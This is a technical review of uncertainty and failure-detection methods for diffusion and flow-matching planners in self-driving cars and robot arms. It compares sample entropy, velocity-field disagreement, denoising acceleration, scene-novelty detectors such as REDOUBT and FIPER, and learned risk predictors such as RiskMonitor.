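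A closed-loop test is more informative but inconclusive. When the car was set to brake if the variance exceeded 0.4, its driving score rose from 76.4 to 78.1 on the LAV benchmark but fell from 62.6 to 61.9 on Longest6, where more drives ran out of time. Both changes were smaller than the standard deviations, which were 4 to 6 points. On LAV, driving 1 km/h slower throughout produced a similar gain, although with more timeouts. Wintel and colleagues report that the variance exceeded 0.4 in fewer than 0.001% of about 700,000 frames on Longest6, which is at most seven frames. Braking that rarely could hardly change the score, so either the percentage is a misprint or the difference on Longest6 is due to chance.

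Spread among samples can also come from the training setup. EnDfuser receives only the next point on its route. When a plan reached past that point, the samples fanned out sideways because the planner had no route instruction beyond it. This sideways spread does not affect the speed score, but it would affect a score based on the final waypoint.

Samples can help choose a plan as well as trigger an alarm. *UnsDrive* (2026) describes a flow-based planner for unstructured scenes that generates several candidate motions from different noise and weighs the quality of each against how drivable and visible the ground is.

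Drawing extra samples slows large robot controllers more than it slows EnDfuser. *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (Ben-Ami, Netzer et al., 2026) reports that a robot-arm model took 68 ms to produce one plan, and 583 ms when an existing method drew 20 plans to compute their entropy. It also reports that the entropy can be inflated when a task has several good strategies. When a robot had to put two coffee pots on a stove, the sampled plans were all reasonable but differed in which pot to take first.

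Their alternative measures the uncertainty around one generated plan. *Uncertainty in a Single Pass* (2026) derives a formula of the kind they use, which obtains the remaining covariance from the velocity field:

$$\text{Cov}(x_1 \mid x_s) = \frac{(1-s)^2}{s}\big[I + (1-s)J\big], \qquad J = \frac{\partial v}{\partial x}$$

The matrix $J$ describes how the velocity changes when the unfinished plan shifts slightly. If only one final plan is possible, the velocity field pulls every shifted plan back to it, $J$ equals $-I/(1-s)$, and the covariance is zero. A weaker pull means the final plan is more uncertain.

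If the drivers within each branch of the fork vary with a standard deviation of 20 cm, the variance across many samples is 25.04 m², of which 25 m² is from the choice of branch and 0.04 m² is from variation within a branch. Ben-Ami and colleagues compute their score at $s = 0.9$, when the branch is already settled, so the score would reflect only the variation within a branch.

They used the score to decide how many planned actions a robot should execute before replanning. Computing it took 204 ms, about a third of the time needed for 20 samples. When objects were moved from their usual places, robots using the score succeeded in 49.2% of attempts, compared with 48.7% for the sampling method and 47.2% for a fixed replanning interval. On kitchen tasks, the success rate was 52.3% with the score, 47.1% with sampling, and 51.8% with the better of two fixed intervals. These tests show some benefit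 from using the score to time replans, but give little evidence of how many failures it would catch as an alarm.

### Disagreement between two velocity fields

Comparing plans from two separately trained networks has the same problem when there are multiple strategies. If both networks have learned that drivers take each branch of the fork equally often, random samples from the two will take opposite branches half the time. The samples will differ by 5 m on average even though the networks have learned the same distribution.

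Römer and colleagues avoid this by comparing the networks' velocities at the same unfinished plan. If both networks have learned the same mixture of left and right, their velocities match and the disagreement is zero. The theoretical basis is an identity for the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p^1 \,\|\, p^2) = \int_0^1 \frac{s}{1-s}\; \mathbb{E}_{x_s \sim p_s^1}\Big[\lVert v^1(x_s,s) - v^2(x_s,s)\rVert^2\Big]\, ds$$

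The proof follows the divergence from noise to finished plan:

1. Both models start from the same noise distribution, so the divergence at $s = 0$ is zero.
2. As $s$ increases, the divergence grows at a rate equal to the average product of two differences: the difference between the velocities, and the difference between the gradients of the log densities.
3. For the straight-line blend used in training, the difference between the gradients is $s/(1-s)$ times the difference between the velocities. The product is therefore a weighted square, and adding it up from 0 to 1 gives the identity.

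The divergence, averaged over pairs of networks, is an approximate upper bound on mutual information, which measures how much ensemble members contradict each other. To compute the score, called velocity-field disagreement (VFD), the software generates a small batch of plans with one network and evaluates the other network's velocity at every step. It squares the gap between the two velocities at each step, multiplies it by that step's weight and averages over the steps. Then it swaps the networks, repeats the calculation and averages the two results. With ten steps, the weight is 0 at the first step, 1 halfway and 9 at the last, so a velocity gap of 0.1 contributes 0, 0.01 and 0.09 respectively before averaging.

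Römer and colleagues tested VFD on two vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, and on a world-action model, which also learns to predict future images. Training such models from scratch is expensive, so they fine-tuned one pre-trained model twice with the data in different orders. The two copies therefore share any mistakes from pre-training, and VFD can't detect these.

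Across ten long household tasks in simulation, those with higher VFD in the opening scene tended to have lower success rates. The rank correlation had a magnitude of 0.71 and 0.53 for the two vision-language-action models and 0.44 for the world-action model. The entropy of samples from a single network correlated more weakly with success for the vision-language-action models, with magnitudes of 0.31 and 0.14. For the world-action model, tasks with higher entropy tended to have higher success rates.

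The main measure of failure detection was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes without a false alarm. VFD averaged 72% over two simulated benchmarks and a real robot arm, 8 percentage points above the best alternative, a detector of unfamiliar scenes. The gain came from fewer false alarms, as VFD raised no false alarm in 81% of successful attempts, compared with 58% for the scene detector. If these figures cover the same tests, VFD caught about 63% of failures and the scene detector about 70%, so an operator who can tolerate frequent alarms might prefer the scene detector.

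On the real robot, cheaper versions lost only a few points:

| Version | Balanced accuracy | Extra time per plan |
|---|---|---|
| Four networks | 78% | 251 ms |
| Two networks | 73% | 89 ms |
| Two networks, compared at one step for one sample | 70% | 32 ms |
| One network and a copy with slightly perturbed weights | 68% | 29 ms |

The perturbed copy needs no second round of training, which makes it attractive for a frozen planner.

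### How much one path bends

Denoising acceleration requires no second network and no extra samples. Rao and colleagues compute it from the velocities $v_0, v_1, \dots$ that the planner produces anyway while generating one plan. Over the first $p$ steps, the score is

$$\text{accel}_p = \frac{p\,\sum_{t=1}^{p-1} \lVert v_t - v_{t-1}\rVert}{\sum_{t=0}^{p-1} \lVert v_t\rVert}$$

The score is the sum of the lengths of the changes in velocity, divided by the average speed. A straight path at constant speed has no changes, so its score is 0. For three steps with velocities (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), the two changes have lengths 0.63 and 0.89 and every speed is 1, so the score is $3 \times 1.53 / 3$, or about 1.53. The score also counts changes of speed along a straight line, as at the fork, where the four velocities in the table give 1.67. If all drivers had gone left, the score there would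 be 0.

A bend indicates uncertainty because of how the velocity depends on the expected final plan, $m(s)$. Differentiating the velocity along the path gives

$$v'(s) = \frac{m'(s)}{1-s}$$

The velocity therefore changes only when the expected final plan changes, as it did at the fork when the left branch became more likely. If the possible final plans are close together, the average score grows in proportion to their variance. A single path can still fail to reflect this variance. For example, the path can be straight if the plans differ only in their sideways position and the random start has no sideways component.

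Rao and colleagues compared the score with the largest distance between plans resampled for the same scene. The rank correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.83 across four robot models, each tested on two or three benchmarks, and a small test network tested on one. Stopping before the end usually improved the correlation, because the last steps amplify small errors in the learned velocities. The best stopping point for each case gave correlations of 0.59 to 0.84, but choosing that point requires the resampled plans.

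They also tested the score as a failure alarm in eight simulated settings and on a real two-armed robot. The monitor added up how far the score exceeded its usual level and raised an alarm when the total passed a threshold, set for false alarms in about 10% of successful attempts. The share of failures caught was:

| Detector | Extra requirement | Average | Range over nine settings |
|---|---|---|---|
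| Denoising acceleration | none | 69% | 40–94% |
| Straightness of the path (direct distance divided by path length) | none | 65% | 42–87% |
| Second network trained on successes and failures | labelled failures | 64% | 23–83% |
| Entropy of samples | 16–32 samples | 58% | 25–85% |
| Density model of familiar scenes | recorded successes | 46% | 21–89% |

Denoising acceleration was best or joint best in only two of the nine settings, and it leads overall because it never failed badly. The trained detectors also had little data to learn from, at most 32 recorded attempts. The density model in the last row is the same type as the scene detector that came second to VFD in Römer and colleagues' tests, but that detector learned from the controllers' full training data.

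The score can also show which part of a plan is uncertain. When an operator covered the camera on the real robot's left wrist, the score for the left arm's movements rose from 0.057 to an average of 0.095, while the right arm's barely changed. The left arm's alarm came 1.2 seconds after the operator covered the camera. In a car, separate scores for steering and speed might distinguish uncertainty about the route around an obstacle from uncertainty about when to brake.

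Many of the missed failures were confident mistakes. In one simulated task, the robot was instructed to turn off a burner but turned on the wrong one, and the score stayed low throughout. The error arose in the part of the network that processes images and language, which then passed a clear but wrong goal to the movement generator. The score also missed failures caused by tiny position errors, such as when the robot missed a small button.

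### Estimating the spread during training

Other methods do most of the computation during training. *Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion* (Xue, Kam et al., 2026) trains a small network to estimate the curvature of the diffusion model's log density around a generated trajectory (how sharply it falls off). For a Gaussian, this curvature is $1/\sigma^2$, so a curvature of 25 per m² means a spread $\sigma$ of 20 cm. The network outputs a spread for each time step, and together these form a tube around the trajectory. Running the network adds about 0.7 ms to the diffusion model's 12.2 ms.

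Xue and colleagues tested the tubes in a simulated corridor where a robot had to avoid pedestrians. With nine pedestrians, the robot reached its goal in 93% of runs using the tubes, 82–83% when it estimated the spread using 64 to 256 samples, and 90% with a forecast that assumed constant velocity. The researchers attribute the weak results of sampling to its computation time, which reduced how often the robot could update its controls. Success with the tubes fell to 86% without a final rescaling on held-out data, so calibration accounted for much of the method's advantage.

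In 30 trials in which a person reached into a real robot arm's workspace, the arm succeeded 70% of the time with tubes, 53% with 64 samples and 47% with 128 samples. These tubes describe where a person may move. The tests show that the estimates help a robot keep its distance, but not whether a wide tube around the robot's own plan predicts failure.

Lao Beyer and Karaman (2026), in *Flow Matching with Uncertainty Quantification and Guidance*, add an output for the variance of each velocity, $\sigma^2$, and carry it through the generation process. For one coordinate and a step of size $\Delta s$, the variance of the unfinished output changes as follows:

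$$\text{Var}[x_{s+\Delta s}] \approx \text{Var}[x_s] + (\sigma\,\Delta s)^2 + 2\,\Delta s\, J\, \text{Var}[x_s]$$

The middle term adds the new velocity error. The last term shrinks the earlier error when the field pulls neighbouring paths together ($J < 0$) and enlarges it when the field pushes them apart. With an earlier variance of 0.04, a step of 0.1, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $J = -2$, the new variance is $0.04 + 0.0025 - 0.016 = 0.0265$. Discarding the most uncertain outputs improved the measured quality of generated images. Lao Beyer and Karaman did not test the method on planners, which can fail in a different way from image generators, for example by producing a smooth plan that leads into a parked van.

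*Fisher-Preserving Guidance* (Ren, Bi et al., 2026) measures how strongly the generated plan reacts to small changes in the encoded camera images, and uses the result to combine several candidate paths for a mobile robot. This sensitivity indicates which plans would hold up if the view were slightly different, but a stable plan can still be wrong.

### Ambiguity and lack of knowledge

Most of these scores respond to aleatoric uncertainty, to both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, or to a mixture that depends on the scene. In a small experiment, Rao and colleagues trained a network on three inputs that each had one correct region of outputs and three that each had two, then tested it on unseen inputs. In the examples they display, the spread of samples was 0.08 for a training input with one correct region, 0.75 for a training input with two, and 0.44 for an unseen input. An alarm set at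 0.5 would flag the harmless ambiguity of the two-region input and miss the unseen one.

| Score | What it responds to |
|---|---|
| Spread of samples | both kinds, without separating them |
| Covariance around one plan (Ben-Ami and colleagues) | ambiguity that remains within the chosen strategy |
| Velocity-field disagreement | mainly epistemic uncertainty |
| Denoising acceleration | aleatoric uncertainty in theory, both in experiments |
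| Tubes from curvature (Xue and colleagues) | aleatoric uncertainty |
| Predicted velocity variance (Lao Beyer and Karaman) | expected error of the learned velocities, estimated from training data |

The formulas for denoising acceleration describe the distribution of correct plans for a given input. The denoising path also tends to bend in unfamiliar scenes, but Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not explain this. VFD is the only score in the table designed to isolate epistemic uncertainty, and it does so only to the extent that the two networks differ where data are lacking.

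### From robot arms to cars

Driving planners often generate a plan in very few steps, which weakens both VFD and denoising acceleration. *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents the small number of steps as a main advantage of flow matching, and describes a planner called GoalFlow that needs only one pass. A single step produces only one velocity, so there is no change for denoising acceleration to measure. VFD would also be zero, however much the networks disagreed, because its weight at the first step is 0. EnDfuser takes two steps, which would give denoising acceleration one velocity change to measure. The robot controllers that Rao and colleagues tested took four or ten steps.

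An engineer could run extra steps just for the monitor, but this would use up some of the time saved. The formulas for both scores also assume that the planner starts from pure Gaussian noise. Planners such as DiffusionDrive instead start from predefined trajectories with added noise, so the formulas would need adapting.

The robot tests also count late alarms as detections. In one of Rao and colleagues' examples, a jug slipped from the gripper, the score then rose sharply, and the alarm came several planning steps later. This counted as a detected failure because the attempt continued until it ran out of time. With one model, successful attempts lasted 15.5 planning steps on average and failed ones 28 to 52, so the accumulated score had more time to reach the threshold in failed attempts. An alarm this late can still save a robot from pointless work after a slip, but it would not prevent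 a collision.

Many failures in the real-robot tests came from deliberate disturbances, such as a person moving objects or covering a camera. The closest equivalents in driving are a blocked sensor or an unexpected obstacle. An oncoming driver who accelerates while the car is turning left is a different case, because the scene may look normal when the planner decides to go. A driving test of whether these scores help in that case would have to count only alarms raised while the car can still brake or wait.

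## Detecting scenes unlike the training data

A monitor can also check the scene instead of the plan. If the scene is unlike anything in the training data, the planner has had little chance to learn how to handle it, even if its plan looks smooth or confident.

Most such monitors use the planner's own encoder, which turns images or lists of road users into a vector of numbers, often a few hundred long. The rest of the network computes the plan from this vector. An engineer runs the encoder on familiar scenes and stores the vectors. The monitor then compares each new scene's vector with the stored ones to measure how typical it is.

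Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, found that their detector worked much better on these encoder vectors than on raw camera images. They attribute this to the encoder filtering out visual details that don't matter for the task. But the detector also misses anything the encoder misses, a limitation it shares with output heads on a shared encoder.

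### Distances between scene vectors

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a vector $z$ is from the average training vector $\mu$, in units of standard deviations:

$$d_M(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how widely the training vectors spread in each direction. The nearest-neighbour score is simpler. It is the distance from $z$ to the $k$-th closest training vector, $z_{(k)}$:

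$$d_k(z) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

Suppose each vector has only two numbers and the training set has four scenes: two city streets at (−4, 1) and (−4, −1), and two motorways at (4, 1) and (4, −1). Their average is (0, 0), and their standard deviation is 4 horizontally and 1 vertically. With $k = 1$, three new scenes get these scores:

| New scene | Vector | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest-neighbour score |
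|---|---|---|---|
| Another motorway | (4, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Motorway in thick fog | (4, 3) | 3.2 | 2 |
| Car park | (0, 0) | 0 | 4.1 |

Fog shifts the motorway scene by 3 units in a direction in which the training scenes hardly vary, so the scene's Mahalanobis distance more than triples. The car park scene gets the lowest possible Mahalanobis distance because it lies exactly at the average of the training scenes, even though none of them are near it. This happens because the training scenes form two separate clusters, which a single average and spread can't describe.

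The nearest-neighbour score detects that the car park is unlike the training data, but the car has to store and search the training vectors. A version that needs less storage and computation compresses the vectors, groups them into 64 clusters and measures the distance from the current scene to the nearest cluster centre.

### Random networks and normalising flows

Random network distillation replaces the stored vectors with two small networks. The target network $g$ has random weights that never change, so its outputs have no meaning. The predictor network $f$ learns to reproduce those outputs for familiar scenes. At runtime, the score is the gap between them:

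$$s(z) = \lVert f(z) - g(z) \rVert$$

Suppose one number describes each scene, all familiar scenes lie between 0 and 5, and the target outputs the absolute value of its input. The predictor learns to return its input unchanged. For a scene at −2, the target outputs 2 and the predictor outputs −2, so the score is 4. For a scene at 100, both output 100 and the score is 0, even though this scene is much further from the familiar ones. Real targets and predictors have several layers and many outputs, so they are less likely to agree by accident, but they still can.

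A normalising flow is a reversible network that maps familiar vectors to Gaussian noise. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) trains one by flow matching, the method that many robot controllers use to generate plans. Its monitor, FAIL-Detect, passes a new scene's vector through the flow and uses the squared length of the output as the score. For two-dimensional vectors, the squared length of Gaussian noise averages 2. A scene mapped to (3, 2) scores 13, which Gaussian noise exceeds only 0.15% of the time.

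FAIL-Detect can use several other scores, including a version of random network distillation that also receives the planned actions. Xu and colleagues compared the scores on four simulated manipulation tasks, each with and without a 10 cm camera shift partway through, and on two tasks with real robot arms. The flow score was the most consistent. It took about 0.04 seconds per step, compared with 1.45 seconds for a method that draws 256 plans. Choosing the best score for each setting gave an average balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robots, but an engineer wouldn't know in advance which score to choose.

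The alarms often coincided with visible mistakes, such as an object slipping from the gripper. A scene score can therefore detect the consequences of a bad plan as well as unusual surroundings. As with denoising acceleration, though, an alarm triggered by those consequences may come too late to prevent a collision.

False alarms were a serious problem on the real robots. In one task, a robot trained with white and grey towels had to clean up a spill with a green one. When Xu and colleagues set the thresholds using successful runs in familiar settings, most detectors raised many more false alarms in the changed settings, and some flagged nearly every success. Xu and colleagues suggest that many of these successes were slow or jerky enough to count as failures. That may be reasonable for some runs, but an operator who only needs the spill cleaned up would still consider the alarms false.

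### Combining the scene with the plan

FIPER, the monitor by Römer, Kobras and colleagues, raises an alarm only when two scores are high at the same time. One is the random network distillation score of the scene vector, summed over recent steps. The other is the entropy of many sampled plans, computed by sorting the planned positions at each time step into bins. FIPER uses only successful runs to establish what is normal for each score, 50 per task in simulation and 10 on real robots.

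The tests covered three simulated tasks and two real ones, with changes such as differently sized blocks or a twisted rope. The averages were:

| Detector | Failures caught | Successes flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest cluster centre | 99% | 76% | 61% |
| Random network distillation | 89% | 55% | 67% |
| Normalising flow, as in FAIL-Detect | 55% | 16% | 69% |
| Entropy of sampled plans | 92% | 44% | 74% |
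| FIPER | 92% | 35% | 78% |

None of the scene detectors did as well as the entropy of the plans. FIPER's advantage over entropy alone comes mostly from one task, in which a real robot pushed a chair. Adding the scene score in that task reduced false alarms from 40% to 7% of successful runs, a difference of around four runs, since about two-thirds of the 20 test runs succeeded. In the three simulated tasks, which had 300 to 800 test runs each, it reduced false alarms by only 1 to 3 percentage points. Römer and colleagues chose each detector's time window and threshold type using these test results, so all the figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

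### REDOUBT's density model

REDOUBT, the system by Wang and colleagues, applies the idea to driving. It estimates the probability density of a scene's vector, including a correction that FAIL-Detect's flow score leaves out:

1. After training the planner, engineers freeze its encoder and train a flow-matching network on the vectors of familiar scenes. The network learns a velocity field $v$ that moves random starting points $z_0$ to realistic scene vectors $z_1$.
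2. While driving, the software encodes the current scene as $z_1$ and follows the velocity field backwards to find the matching starting point $z_0$.
3. It computes the density of the starting distribution at $z_0$.
4. It corrects this density for how much the flow stretched or squeezed the space on the way to $z_1$.

The starting distribution is a mixture of $N$ Gaussians with equal weights, means $\mu_i$ and variances $\sigma_i^2$, which gives the log-likelihood

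$$\log p_1(z_1) = \log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{N}(z_0;\, \mu_i, \sigma_i^2 I)\Big) - \int_0^1 \nabla\!\cdot v(z_s, s)\, ds$$

The divergence $\nabla\!\cdot v$ is positive where the flow spreads points apart and negative where it pushes them together. Suppose a scene vector is a single number, the starting distribution is a standard Gaussian, and the flow halves all distances. The integral of the divergence is then −0.69, because halving distances doubles the density and ln 2 is 0.69. A scene at 0.5 comes from a starting point of 1, so its log-likelihood is −1.42 + 0.69 = −0.73. A scene at 1.5 comes from 3 and has a log-likelihood of −5.42 + 0.69 = −4.73, so its density is about 55 times lower.

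Wang and colleagues then average the log-likelihood with a measure of the planner's confidence, which they compute from the probabilities the planner gives its candidate trajectories. The score they report as unfamiliarity therefore depends partly on the planner's output.

### How well it recognises rare scenes

The nuPlan dataset of recorded drives labels 73 types of scenario. Wang and colleagues treated the more frequent half of the types, which make up 95% of the data, as familiar and the rest as unfamiliar. They trained four planners (PlanTF, PLUTO, GameFormer and PlanScope) on 300,000 familiar scenarios, then tested them on 19,685 scenarios of both kinds. The tests used recorded drives, simulations in which other road users ignored the car, and simulations in which they reacted to it.

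Here AUROC measures how well a score separates unfamiliar scenes from familiar ones. Averaged over the four planners, it was:

| Test | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour | REDOUBT, density only | REDOUBT, density and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded drives (open loop) | 73% | 76% | 83% | 85% |
| Closed loop, others don't react | 75% | 75% | 78% | 83% |
| Closed loop, others react | 74% | 76% | 81% | 82% |

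The density model alone outperformed the nearest-neighbour score by 3 to 8 percentage points, and the planner's confidence added as many as 5 more. The benefit of density depended on the planner. When other road users didn't react, density alone reached 83% for PlanScope but only 69% for PlanTF. The mixture of Gaussians helped mainly in reactive simulation, where replacing it with a single Gaussian lowered the AUROC of the full score from 82% to 75%.

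Wang and colleagues also report a false positive rate of 61% at 95% detection in reactive simulation, and of 55% and 60% in the other two tests. Familiar scenes are the positives in this calculation, so these rates are the share of unfamiliar scenes that the monitor misses, not its false alarm rate. In reactive simulation, a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar scenes would raise false alarms in the other 5% and detect 39% of unfamiliar scenes. In the original data, where only 5% of scenes are of the rarer types, about 29% of alarms would be for unfamiliar scenes.

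Some of these errors may be due to the labels. A scene of a rare type can still look much like a common one, in which case a low score is reasonable. The test also leaves out much of what makes real scenes unfamiliar. As Xiong and colleagues note, REDOUBT assumes that the planner is given the true positions of objects and lanes. Fog or a dirty camera can't affect that input, so the results don't show whether the score would detect them.

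### The four-way table and the 90.5% recall

REDOUBT combines the scene score with a second network that predicts collisions and departures from the road. A decision counts as uncertain when the predicted risk is high. This gives four combinations, of which Wang and colleagues class only one as safe:

| | Certain decision | Uncertain decision |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar scene** | Safe: driving straight across a junction | Unsafe: turning left in dense traffic, with a collision |
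| **Unfamiliar scene** | Unsafe: an unprotected turn across traffic | Unsafe: crossing a drop-off area and leaving the road |

A monitor would miss the collision in dense traffic if it checked only the scene, and would accept the unprotected turn if it checked only the decision.

The complete system's recall of 90.5% comes from reactive simulation, in which two simpler methods found 66% and 55% of the cases counted as unsafe. The paper breaks the 90.5% down as follows:

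| | Share of all cases counted as unsafe |
|---|---|
| Flagged: familiar scene with a driving violation | 1.2% |
| Flagged: unfamiliar scene without a violation | 10.7% |
| Flagged: unfamiliar scene with a violation | 78.6% |
| Missed | 9.5% |

Unfamiliar scenes account for 89.4 of the 90.5 percentage points of recall. Since every unfamiliar scene counts as unsafe by definition, a monitor could reach at least 89.4% just by recognising the rare scenario types. The recall figure therefore mostly measures how well the monitor recognises rare scenes.

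We can learn very little from it about failures in familiar scenes, which make up most driving. The system flagged 1.2 percentage points' worth of them, but the paper doesn't report how many of the missed cases were also in familiar scenes. The system could have caught anywhere from 11% of failures in familiar scenes, if all the missed cases were there, to 100%, if none were.

The breakdown also implies that 88% of the flagged unfamiliar scenes involved a driving violation, which is very high even for scenes missing from the training data. The rate may be this high because the count includes violations that the second network predicted but that did not happen.

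Wang and colleagues also don't report the threshold or the number of false alarms for this test, so the comparison with the two simpler methods is hard to interpret. The complete system must have flagged at least 90% of unfamiliar scenes, but the scene score detects only 39% of them when it flags 5% of familiar ones. Either the second network flagged most of the rest, or the threshold was low enough to cause many more false alarms in familiar scenes.

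### Whether unfamiliarity is the right target

In a survey of monitors for perception systems, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, argue for the criterion that Xiong and colleagues adopted, which is whether a monitor catches wrong outputs. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, give the fuller argument. They define a network's scope as the set of inputs for which its output is correct:

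$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

For an input $x$, $f(x)$ is the network's output and $\Omega(x)$ is the right answer. The ideal monitor rejects every input where $f(x) \neq \Omega(x)$. Replacing the network changes which inputs the monitor should reject, but not which inputs are unfamiliar, because that depends only on the training data.

Unfamiliarity is also a matter of degree. Guérin and colleagues brightened small photographs step by step, and a network's accuracy at recognising the objects in them fell from 94% on the originals to 80%, 55% and 38%. Any cutoff for calling the photographs unfamiliar would be arbitrary, but the network either recognises the object in a given photograph or doesn't. Failure is less clear-cut for planners, since a scene can have several good plans, but engineers can still define it by collisions or by leaving the road.

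FIPER's test data show how far apart unfamiliarity and failure can be. Römer and colleagues report how often the robot succeeded in familiar and changed settings, which makes it possible to calculate how an alarm would perform if it flagged every run in a changed setting and no others:

| Task | Success rate, familiar setting | Success rate, changed setting | Failures caught | Successes flagged |
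|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 89% | 57% | 92% | 66% |
| Stacking blocks | 60% | 36% | 83% | 64% |
| Pushing a T-shaped object | 40% | 29% | 54% | 42% |

This hypothetical alarm detects changed settings perfectly, yet its balanced accuracy as a failure detector would be only 56–63%, compared with 66–73% for FIPER on the same tasks. Better novelty detection alone would not close this gap. A real scene detector can outperform the alarm if it also reacts when a run in a familiar setting goes wrong. On the block-stacking task, random network distillation reached 70%, against 59% for the alarm.

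In their 2026 paper on velocity-field disagreement, Römer and colleagues argue that a shift in the input is not a reliable sign of failure for modern robot controllers, because these controllers learn from large, varied datasets and can handle many new scenes. In their tests, random network distillation, the scene score from FIPER, flagged 46% of successful attempts, more than twice as many as velocity-field disagreement did. If planners keep getting better at handling new scenes, unfamiliarity will become a weaker sign of failure.

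These results support judging a monitor by the failures it catches, but checking the scene may still be useful. Scores based on the plan miss failures in which the planner is confidently wrong, and an unusual scene may be the only warning of some of them.

FIPER and REDOUBT both combine the scene check with a second score. FIPER raises an alarm only if both scores are high, which reduces false alarms but misses confident mistakes in unfamiliar scenes. REDOUBT raises an alarm if either score is high, which catches those mistakes but also flags every harmless scene that looks unusual. Römer and colleagues tested both rules. Requiring both scores to be high caught 91% of failures and flagged 35% of successes. Requiring only one, with stricter thresholds, caught 93% of failures but flagged 57% of successes. For these robot tasks, the extra failures caught hardly justify the additional false alarms.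 A car might need to raise an alarm on either score if those extra failures were collisions, but no comparable test exists for driving.

Engineers can improve a scene check by changing what it treats as normal. Guérin and colleagues found that monitors of image classifiers work better if engineers first remove the training examples that the classifier gets wrong. FIPER and FAIL-Detect similarly learn from successful runs. REDOUBT's density model learns from familiar scenes whether or not the planner drives well in them, so a junction type where the planner often crashes can still look normal. Engineers could easily leave out the scenes where the planner fails, but the density model might still score those scenes as typical if they closely resemble ones where the planner succeeds.

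Scene scores have uses besides predicting failure. Wang and colleagues suggest recording flagged scenes so that engineers can prioritize them in later training, a use in which false alarms do little harm. A scene score can also indicate when other monitors are less reliable. A network that predicts collisions learns from recorded scenes, just as the planner does. If those recordings contain no drop-off areas, a low predicted risk in a drop-off area is a guess, and a high unfamiliarity score is a reason not to rely on it.

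## Training a second network to predict the planner's errors

Scene detectors are trained on driving recordings to recognize familiar scenes, but those recordings also show what happened next. Engineers can run the planner on the recordings, score each plan against the recorded outcome, and train a second network to predict that score from the information available to the car at planning time.

*Learning Loss for Active Learning* (Yoo and Kweon, 2019) calls this loss prediction. Yoo and Kweon used it to choose which images people should label next for an image-recognition network, picking those with the highest predicted loss. Their loss prediction module is a small network that takes features from several layers of the main network and outputs the predicted loss as a single number.

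### Learning to rank errors

The obvious way to train such a module is to penalise the squared difference between the predicted and actual loss. Yoo and Kweon tried this, and it worked poorly. The module and the main network trained together, so the losses shrank as the main network improved, and the module mostly tracked their general level. Yoo and Kweon therefore trained it on pairs of images. If image $i$ has a higher actual loss than image $j$, and $\hat l_i$ and $\hat l_j$ are the predictions, the penalty is

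$$\max\big(0,\; 1 - (\hat l_i - \hat l_j)\big)$$

Suppose the actual losses are 0.9 and 0.2. Predictions of 0.5 and 0.3 are in the right order but only 0.2 apart, so the penalty is 0.8. Predictions of 2.5 and 1.2 incur no penalty, although both are far from the actual losses. A module trained this way can rank errors but not estimate their size.

The module ordered 91% of test pairs correctly for image classification, about 75% for locating body joints and about 70% for object detection. Random guessing would get 50%. Yoo and Kweon list the lower accuracy on the two harder tasks as a limitation. This limitation matters for planning, which also requires the network to output positions.

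Freezing the planner keeps its losses from shrinking while the second network trains, so engineers can compute the planner's error on each recording just once. They can then train the second network to predict the size of that error or whether it exceeds a limit.

### Early failure predictors for driving

In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) built a failure predictor for a network that turns camera images into a steering angle and a speed. They labelled a moment hazardous if either output would differ from the human driver's by more than a set amount at any time in the next two seconds. The two seconds were meant to give a person time to take over. Like displacement error, this label wrongly counts a reasonable alternative manoeuvre as a failure.

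Hecker and colleagues split their 150,000 driving sequences into three equal parts. They trained the driving network on the first part and the failure predictor on the second, and tested both on the third. The predictor needs its own data because a network's errors on its training data are unrealistically small, the same problem that makes predicted spreads too narrow. The split leaves each network with fewer sequences to learn from.

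*Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) described a network that predicts steering error from saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the steering output. Its training target was still the difference from a human driver's steering. More recent systems predict violations such as collisions.

### How RiskMonitor works

RiskMonitor, by Xiong and colleagues, predicts whether a plan will bring the car too close to another road user. It attaches to a frozen planner such as UniAD or VAD, which detects road users in camera images, forecasts their movements and plans the car's path. Just before producing coordinates, these planners represent each road user as a vector called a motion token, and the car's plan as a vector called a planning token.

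The basic version, RiskMonitor-T, uses only these tokens:

1. It turns the planning token into a query vector $q$, and the motion token of each road user $a$ into a key vector $k_a$ and a value vector $v_a$.
2. It compares the query with every key to decide how much weight each road user gets.
3. It adds up the value vectors using those weights, and a small network turns the sum $z$ into a risk between 0 and 1.

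The second and third steps use an attention mechanism, where $d$ is the length of the key vectors:

$$w_a = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_a/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_b \exp(q \cdot k_b/\sqrt{d})} \qquad\qquad z = \sum_a w_a v_a$$

If there are two road users and $q \cdot k_a/\sqrt{d}$ is 2 for one and 0 for the other, their weights are 88% and 12%. The network learns which road users matter for a given plan, so a car about to cross the planned path can get far more weight than one parked behind the self-driving car.

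RiskMonitor-G adds explicit geometry. For each road user, it computes 119 numbers from the planner's own output. Most of them are offsets between the road user's forecast position and the car's planned position at half-second steps up to three seconds ahead, for six possible paths. The monitor adds an encoding of these numbers to the motion token. Another small network gives each road user a separate risk score $r_a$, and the highest one contributes directly to the result:

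$$P = \sigma\big(m(z) + \max_a r_a\big)$$

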